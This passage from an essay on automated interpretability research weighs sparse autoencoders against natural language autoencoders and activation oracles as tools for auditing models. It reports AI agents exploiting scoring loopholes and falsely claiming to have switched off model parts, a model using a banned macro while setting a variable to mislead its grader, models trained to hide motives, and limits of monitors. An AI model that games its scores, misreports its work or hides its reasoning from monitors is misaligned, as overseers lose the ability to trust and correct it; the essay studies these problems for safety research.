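In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a perspective article in *Nature*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may mistake an AI system's knowledge for their own, treat the tools as objective, or think they are exploring every question when they are exploring only those the tools can handle. As a result, a few methods and viewpoints can crowd out the rest, and scientists may "produce more but understand less".

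A database with a million labels could easily cause the second illusion. Browsing it may feel like looking through everything a model represents, but a circular representation of the weekdays has no entry of its own. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a Yale University press release about the article, Crockett says that replacing people's diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo some of the progress science has made in including more perspectives.

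The article is an argument about risks and did not measure whether research had become narrower. Later experiments with agents provided some direct evidence.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

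The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, they quickly concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, adds that even without directions the agents scored almost three times as high as the humans. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but these too were heavily skewed towards self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

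In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents train small models to behave better in ten respects, such as deceiving users less. The agents began from a shared survey of published methods and had to cite at least five references for each proposal. Anthropic reports that 98 percent of the agents' proposals for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, used the same published technique. The agents also made the least progress on sycophancy, closing 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 96 percent for reward hacking. The lack of variety may have held them back, or sycophancy may be harder to fix and the other techniques may be worse.

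This is evidence that agents follow the literature when nothing directs them elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they need a human to think for them. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and used them as starting points for new runs, which did no better than runs where the agents chose their own. Assigned directions did help in the other experiment, but there each agent had a different direction, while each of these runs started from one idea. The benefit may have come from variety rather than from human insight.

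Agents can also try a variety of methods without questioning the assumptions behind them. All the agents in both experiments accepted the problem and the score they were given, including those with unusual methods. A thousand agents could each try a different penalty for training SAEs without any of them asking whether the model has sparse features.

### People made the same mistake

Human researchers had put years of work into SAEs long before agents could run such projects. Google DeepMind later wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. The team had started this work hoping that SAEs would make any activation readable, but felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether they could. It also noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own members,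 towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques.

Language models already wrote labels at the time, but people chose the goals, trained the dictionaries and decided what to do next. Their measured goal rewarded continuing the same work, as the critics expect an agent's goal to do. The team eventually changed direction after comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

Many other doubts about SAEs came from equally ordinary tests. The table lists the main ones, with an assessment of whether an agent could have raised each one if its only task had been to write and grade labels.

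| Doubt | How it arose | Could a labelling agent have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionaries split a concept among several latents | Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes | Only if it had several dictionaries |
| A latent may not fire on much of the text that resembles its examples | Tian and colleagues wrote imitations of firing passages and tested them | Yes, if it could run new text through the model |
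| Many latents fire on passages with nothing in common | Experts read the passages in Kim and colleagues' study | Yes, if its instructions allowed this verdict |
| A linear probe detects harmful requests better | Smith and colleagues ran a baseline | No |
| Random networks can get similar label scores | Heap and colleagues ran a null control | No |
| Latents kept close to random directions get good labels | Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE's training | No |
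| Neurons may not have needed untangling | Cammarata re-examined old circuits and retrained a network | No |

The baseline, the null control and the restricted training required no new theory of neural networks, only labelled examples, a second network and SAE training code. A labelling agent normally has none of these resources, but an agent given them could run all three tests. Chen and colleagues put the cost of language model use at about 4 US dollars an hour per agent, excluding training hardware, compared with the 150 dollars an hour they paid human researchers.

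The doubt about neurons depended much more on a person reinterpreting old evidence. But Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with SAEs had given reason for the same doubt before Cammarata published his essay.

The table is unavoidably biased because it can list only errors that someone has found. It would omit a false assumption that can be exposed only with a concept nobody has yet, like entropy in the joke about the "polysemantic" quantity. The table therefore shows that ordinary tests can reveal serious faults in a paradigm, but not how many faults they miss. People also chose each of these tests, and an agent that can run a control may not think to run it.

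Delegation could also help people find foundational errors, even if only people can find them. Wen and colleagues point out that each hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier work. Someone who no longer has to write labels has more time to ask whether the latents make sense. Automation could hide an error only if it reduced the attention people give to the foundations. This could happen if people stop looking because they think they already understand, as Messeri and Crockett describe, or if reviewers have so much output to check that they miss more mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues describe. Whether either happens depends on what people do with the time they save.

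### A model refutes a field's assumptions

A model trained on a field's literature can overturn what that literature takes for granted. Critics may still doubt this, but a recent result in theoretical computer science is an example. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had long worked with the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent below 2. They had a similar hypothesis, with an exponent of 3, for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Many results about the difficulty of other problems rely on one of these hypotheses.

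In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. A model therefore contributed the main step in refuting assumptions that human experts had relied on for years.

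But the model's job was easier than it would be with SAEs, because the hypotheses were precise enough for a tiny improvement to refute them. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> is only about 1.6 percent smaller than *n*², but the hypothesis ruled out any exponent below 2, so it is false. No similar threshold exists for SAEs. If larger dictionaries keep splitting the latents of smaller ones, a defender can say that the right training objective will stop this, and nobody has said how many failures would prove the defender wrong.

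Experts can also check a proof line by line. They have no comparable procedure for checking Cammarata's claim that a neuron detects V shapes, because people can disagree about which pictures count as V-shaped. Computer scientists also knew they were relying on unproved hypotheses and had named them, so anyone looking for one to refute could find it. In interpretability, an assumption may be hidden in a routine choice, such as the instruction to write one description per latent. Someone has to notice the assumption before an agent can try to refute it.

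Writing the assumptions down would make the two cases more alike. For example, an agent could test the claim that every feature is a single direction by looking for variables that the model stores on circles. It could test the claim that one dictionary captures the features by training dictionaries of many sizes. The computer science result doesn't show whether a model would have written the list of assumptions itself.

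### Agents with open questions

Several research groups have given agents more freedom in doing interpretability research. Most of these experiments show little about whether agents would reject a framing, because the agents had to work within one.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) has agents investigate a model with SAE tools and scores them on how well they rank, activate and steer with latents. The agents designed contrasts that ruled out misleading candidates, but they often misinterpreted their measurements. An agent that objected to using SAEs at all would have had no obvious way to earn points for that objection.

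*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system with more room for conflicting results. Its agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.7, form hypotheses and test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. When the evidence supports a conclusion, the system also checks whether it holds with other methods, datasets or models. This could expose a finding that appears only with an SAE. But the agent that forms hypotheses considers three types of question: whether a behaviour exists, what mechanism causes it, and how people could use that mechanism. None of these covers whether the methods share a mistake, although a user could request such a study.

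Grading can also discourage an agent from questioning accepted results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human researchers on six tasks from published circuit studies, and found that apparent agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. If agents are graded on agreement with published explanations, one that correctly rejects an explanation scores lower than one that repeats it.

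*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) instead includes ten questions with no established answers. One is whether a model has dedicated circuits for how confident it is, separate from what it predicts. An agent can conclude that no such circuits exist, so it can at least reject the assumption behind a particular question.

In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes an automated evaluator that checks whether agents followed their plan, whether their experiments can be repeated, and whether their findings extend to new cases. These checks are necessary because agents sometimes claim to have switched off parts of a model when their code did not do so. But a careful study of a wrong dictionary could pass all of them. Tan argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless people also automate some of the evaluation, and that nobody yet has the tools to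 evaluate the evaluators.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides the best evidence for premise 4. It gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who had written the papers graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. This suggests that, in mid-2026, running experiments was much easier for agents than working out what the experiments should show. However, two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question one way may undervalue a different approach.

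Wen and colleagues' agents found flaws in the framing they were given, but exploited them. In a test with mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher, although the strong model was supposed to learn from that teacher. In a coding test, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from the data but did not predict these tricks.

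The agents discovered that a high score didn't mean what the researchers thought it did. Critics want someone to make the same kind of discovery about label scores. The agents had a reason to exploit the flaw because the score was their goal, and the researchers had to find and disqualify the results. An agent rewarded for showing how a score can mislead would have a reason to report such flaws instead. A person would still need to check its reports, but confirming a specific loophole is usually much faster than finding it.

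### Giving up a method

Agents already abandon ideas when their instructions allow it. Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of steps pushed agents into full experiments on ideas they had not yet tested. Without it, the agents ran small tests first and committed to an idea only if its main assumption held up. Chen and colleagues told agents that started from a human idea to drop it if another approach was clearly better after a fair trial. In both cases, the agents could replace a method but not the goal.

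Google DeepMind advises human researchers to set a time limit for open exploration, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective task that would confirm the findings. If a serious attempt turns up no such task, it advises moving on, and it suggests extending the limit at most once. An agent could follow the same rule without having a new theory. However, the rule can end a good project too early, since some research programmes take decades to succeed.

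Agents can also provide evidence about whether a tool deserves more investment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals gave interpretability agents no clear gains. These tools include activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers could make a similar comparison for SAEs by giving two copies of an agent the same questions about a model but giving only one copy an SAE. If the SAE never helped, that would be a good reason to stop training SAEs, though it wouldn't show which assumption had failed.

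Deciding to abandon a method therefore seems easier to delegate to an agent than proposing a replacement. The main obstacle is that someone has to let the agent's conclusion affect the budget. A company that pays for an agent to label latents has not asked it to assess whether labelling deserves funding.

### A weaker premise

Premise 4 is more defensible if it is restated, without reference to humans, as the claim that automated research is unlikely to expose a foundational error unless it can compare the suspect assumption with an alternative and the result can change or end the project. A labelling pipeline meets neither condition. The restated premise also explains the mistake of the human SAE researchers of 2024, who were free to make such comparisons but at first concentrated on reconstruction and sparsity. It also fits the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, where the alternative was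 a faster method and a proof could settle the question.

For now, people usually supply what the weaker premise requires. They chose the benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' agents and the vague directions that kept Wen and colleagues' agents from converging. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a case study of interpretability, expects useful progress from automation, provided programs can verify the results. It warns that simple forms of automation may help only with problems that have well-specified objectives. People still do most of the work of turning a vague doubt about features into such a problem.

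Given this premise, the critics' conclusion applies more narrowly, to delegating only the labelling, which can increase output while hiding a foundational error. The error is less likely to stay hidden if agents also handle the controls, especially if they are rewarded equally for results that count against SAEs and results that support them.

The original premise could still be true of proposing rival units. People came up with parameter decomposition and the return to neurons, but they have rarely asked agents to invent an alternative, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that agents can't. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both suggest testing AI on research whose results are missing from its training data. For SAEs, researchers could take a model trained only on text from before 2024, give it the early papers and a budget for experiments, and ask it to find out what might be wrong. If it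 came up with null controls or questioned whether neurons needed replacing, that would be evidence against premise 4.

A current model would be a poor test subject because it may have read about these doubts. A model from 2023 would make the test fairer, but it would be much less capable, so its failure would be weak evidence about today's agents. Researchers could instead train a current system only on older text, which would be expensive, or ask today's best agents to criticise a new method whose faults nobody has found yet. It might take years to find out which of those criticisms were right.

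## Whether newer automated methods escape the objection

Some recent methods train a language model to take in a whole activation vector and describe its contents in English. They don't need a list of units to label, unlike methods that label sparse autoencoder (SAE) units or neurons, including those in which agents experiment on each neuron before describing it. Because the newer methods have no dictionary, premise 1 of the critics' argument doesn't apply to them as it stands. The other premises might still apply, because these methods also have a score that rests on an assumption.

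### A round trip through English

The most developed of these methods is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The team included Kantamneni, who had earlier tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, and Marks, who had defended SAEs as a limited tool. An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study, and works in four steps:

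1. The original model reads some text, and researchers record its activation vector *h* at one token in one layer.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with *h* inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It writes a description *z* made up of four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, stops at the layer that *h* came from. It reads only *z* and produces its own estimate of the vector, *R*(*z*).
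4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*. It adjusts the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to accurate estimates.

Both copies therefore work to reduce the same loss, the average squared distance between the vector and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

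This loss rewards descriptions that distinguish activations, even if the descriptions are false or unreadable. Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 when a model is about to rhyme with "rabbit" and 3 when it is about to rhyme with "mouse". If the verbaliser always writes the correct word, the reconstructor can learn to return 1 for "rabbit" and 3 for "mouse", and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the verbaliser always writes the wrong word, because the reconstructor can learn the reverse mapping. The loss rises only if the verbaliser writes the same thing in both cases, because the reconstructor's best output is then 2.

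The words keep their usual meanings mainly because of how training starts. Before the reinforcement learning, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each activation and trained both copies on the summaries. The prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This initial training alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The reinforcement learning then penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from its initial way of writing. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

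### How far the descriptions can be trusted

The team used five tests where it could tell in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that is clear from context. Scores on all five rose during training, some only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. Any good language model would probably do well on these tests if it could read the original text, so they are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

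Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions carried a private code between the two copies. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and each change made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. But paraphrasing preserves false claims as well as true ones, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the descriptions are accurate.

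Many of the statements were false. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records produced the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction improved a great deal during training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same.

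*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why this could happen. Šekrst and Geld imagine describing an activation as firing on words like "sorry" and adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. It may not need the part about softening bad news, which is the actual explanation, and a false explanation in similar words could score just as well.

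An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports them. It compared the true description of an activation with rivals, using a score that depends on reconstruction error. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 56 to 64 percent of those with fluent rivals that had one, two or four statements falsified, where guessing would win half. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found cases where reconstruction depended on a description's wording even though what it said was false.

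The reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to whether statements are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. However, the trend was noisy, and false statements related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as would be expected if the reconstructor responds to topic. They also tested only statements about the input text, and there is no comparable way to look up whether a statement about the model's reasoning is true.

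More training may not help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose a fabrication the model didn't mention. The NLAs' scores all improved early in training, but some fell with longer training. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method so that an NLA can use several layers and tokens at once, handles long transcripts better, and produces fewer false statements.

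### Auditing real and planted problems

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The team suspected the cause was faulty training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they looked.

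In another case, the model used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The team checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE latents affect an answer, and the graphs supported this explanation. The team therefore used an SAE as an independent check on a method that may replace SAEs, even though the foundations of SAEs are disputed.

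The team also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behavior. They took a description produced while Opus was writing a couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, the user had asked for odd numbers, but the model had been giving even ones, which its instructions said would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. This result is harder to dismiss because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may act like an extra instruction, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

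Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared auditing tools by giving agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Training on invented documents had taught the model about 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers, including one in favour of chocolate in recipes. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them while hiding this. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the results. They had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

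NLAs weren't the best tool in every condition. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data often found the invented documents almost at once, and an NLA gave them no advantage. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of NLAs trained on later layers contained no mention of the grading systems.

The result is more ambiguous as evidence about what activations contain. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented documents. An activation about chocolate might have prompted it to recall the rest. The auditor would still learn something true, but it would come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation. Researchers could test for this by starting the verbaliser from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 instead.

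### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles, which came out a few months before NLAs, take a question as well as an activation, such as what language a text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training them on about a million examples, many with known answers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on sixteen such processors.

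Training on questions with known answers rewards oracles for being correct, which NLA training does not do, but a correct answer doesn't always reflect what the model computed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and use that text to answer. If the text is a medical question, the oracle might correctly name the disease even though the model hadn't identified it.

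The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10 percent. They regard an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian as better evidence than an oracle's answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question already suggests an answer. Oracles' answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how a fine-tuned oracle can fail to report particular concepts even though the activation may contain them.

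### What changes when the dictionary goes

Both methods drop several of the commitments that SAEs rely on:

| SAE commitment | Natural language autoencoders | Activation oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Features exist | The loss doesn't need them, but the first training summaries list four or five "features" | Not needed; researchers choose what to ask about |
| Each feature is a direction | Dropped | Dropped |
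| Features are sparse | No penalty, but the description must be short | Dropped |
| One dictionary captures them | Ordinary language replaces the dictionary | Questions and answers replace it |
| The model computes with them | Still needed for any claim about its reasoning | Still needed for any claim about its reasoning |

NLAs also drop the rule of one label per unit, because they have no units. This solves some of the problems with SAEs. If a model stores the days of the week around a circle, an SAE might split the circle into seven latents, whereas an NLA can write "Tuesday" without implying anything about how the model stores it. But an NLA could describe every day correctly without revealing the circle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently show the geometry of a model's representations.

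NLAs also need new assumptions. The main one is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description captures what the model represents. The falsified descriptions are direct evidence against a strong version of this. NLAs also assume that words can express whatever matters, but a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) may be unable to put the trigger into words although other methods can detect it. Finally, they assume that the verbaliser describes only what is in the activation, but a language model can easily invent a plausible motive, which an SAE's encoder is too simple to do.

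Premise 3 therefore applies more strongly to NLAs. Researchers score an SAE's labels after training its dictionary, but they train an NLA directly on the score meant to show that its descriptions are accurate, so a higher score partly reflects more training.

Null controls could still help. Researchers would have to adapt Heap and colleagues' test on random networks, because a copy of a random network can't write English, but they could pair the random network with a trained verbaliser. The random network's activations would still contain traces of the input text. If the resulting descriptions mentioned plans and suspicions as often as descriptions of a trained model do, readers would have to discount such statements about trained models.

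### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a network completely by splitting it into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult to reach, while translating activations into text was making progress.

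Lindsey also gave reasons for urgency. Investigators increasingly want to know why a model has misbehaved, and AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The written reasoning that people use to monitor models is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

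Some of the team's production monitors are already based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a decision about where effort will be most useful, so it is only indirect evidence that the assumptions behind SAEs are false. But it means that one of the main developers of SAEs now depends more on methods whose assumptions are newer and less tested.

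### Why a useful tool may not need a theory

Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, and there is a stronger argument for it than the complaint that full explanations take too long. Researchers who judge a tool only by results they can check without it don't need to believe anything about features, directions or the meaning of a reconstruction score. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6 were faulty whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate, and correcting the data didn't require a theory of activations.

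This way of working also limits the damage from a foundational error. If NLAs rest on a mistake that matters in practice, they should perform worse than some other tool in a fair comparison, and people can stop using them even if no one has identified the mistake. If they keep performing better, the mistake may not matter for the purpose being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his thinking was strongly influenced by Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needed only a simple steering direction.

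Pragmatists can add that people already apply this standard to human judgment. An experienced mechanic may be good at diagnosing engines from their sound but bad at explaining how. The garage's owner can check a diagnosis by opening the engine, and should care more about the mechanic's record than about the explanations.

The argument works best when someone can inspect how the tool works. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the pragmatic approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a practical test had stopped tracking the goal it stood for. A tool's success on old models is evidence that it will work on a new one only if the new model shares whatever made the tool work on the old ones.

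### Reading thoughts that a new model doesn't write down

An NLA's description of a new model's unspoken reasoning is hard to check, because the model's written reasoning doesn't contain the answer and researchers haven't planted a known one in the model. Suppose a model behaves well throughout its safety tests, and an NLA describes it as suspecting that it is being tested. Researchers could ask the model, but it might lie if it were hiding its suspicion.

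Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. They applied the NLA at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions did. By this measure, the model seemed aware on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and on less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered it as expected.

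These checks show that the NLA picks up something connected with testing, but Šekrst and Geld argue that they don't show it is a belief. All the results could be the same if the model merely represented that a prompt looked artificial. The measure is also incomplete. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure found less awareness than the model expressed in its written reasoning, apparently because the 50 points often missed the relevant sentences.

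Pragmatists can reasonably reply that predicting whether test results will carry over to real use doesn't require knowing whether the model believes it is in a test or only notices artificial prompts. Either would make the results less trustworthy, and more realistic tests are a sensible remedy for both. Researchers can also suppress the state and see whether behaviour gets worse, which provides an outside check.

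The answer is weaker when a description concerns something the model has yet to do. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that banned macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though nothing in the model's written reasoning stated this. The descriptions may be right, but anyone who saw the macro and the false variable might suspect deception, so the verbaliser could have inferred it from an activation that held only those two facts.

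Researchers could still test this case by telling the model that nobody will grade the script and seeing whether the false variable disappears. If it does, the description has predicted something that the two facts alone didn't. A plan to misbehave only when real money or real servers are involved would be much harder to test, because testers may be unable to create convincing conditions, and waiting for the plan to succeed would defeat the purpose of testing.

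Researchers can get some known answers by planting hidden states in a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this for awareness of testing and questions an activation oracle about it, swapping the order of "evaluation" and "deployment" in the question to cancel any preference for the later option. Such experiments measure how often a tool finds a planted state. Applying the result to a new model requires assuming that hidden states a model develops on its own resemble planted ones internally.

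Even if newer methods escape the objection, an audit that finds nothing may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has one, and an audit finds such motives 15 percent of the time, the top of the range in Anthropic's test, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6 percent. Ten independent audits would find the motive about 80 percent of the time, but ten audits with the same NLA aren't independent, because all ten will miss a motive that its verbaliser can't express.

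After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. That auditing used more than one tool, so the failure can't be attributed to NLAs specifically. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the reliability and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

The pragmatic reply therefore covers many current uses of NLAs, including tracing bad training data and choosing which tests to make more realistic. But anyone relying on an NLA to warn of plans that nobody can elicit needs some reason to think its descriptions are true, and reconstruction doesn't provide one. A second method of reading activations would help most if it could fail in different ways. NLAs and activation oracles are both retrained copies of the model they examine, so they may miss the same things. A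 linear probe or an SAE is cruder, but it could detect a state that neither copy can describe.
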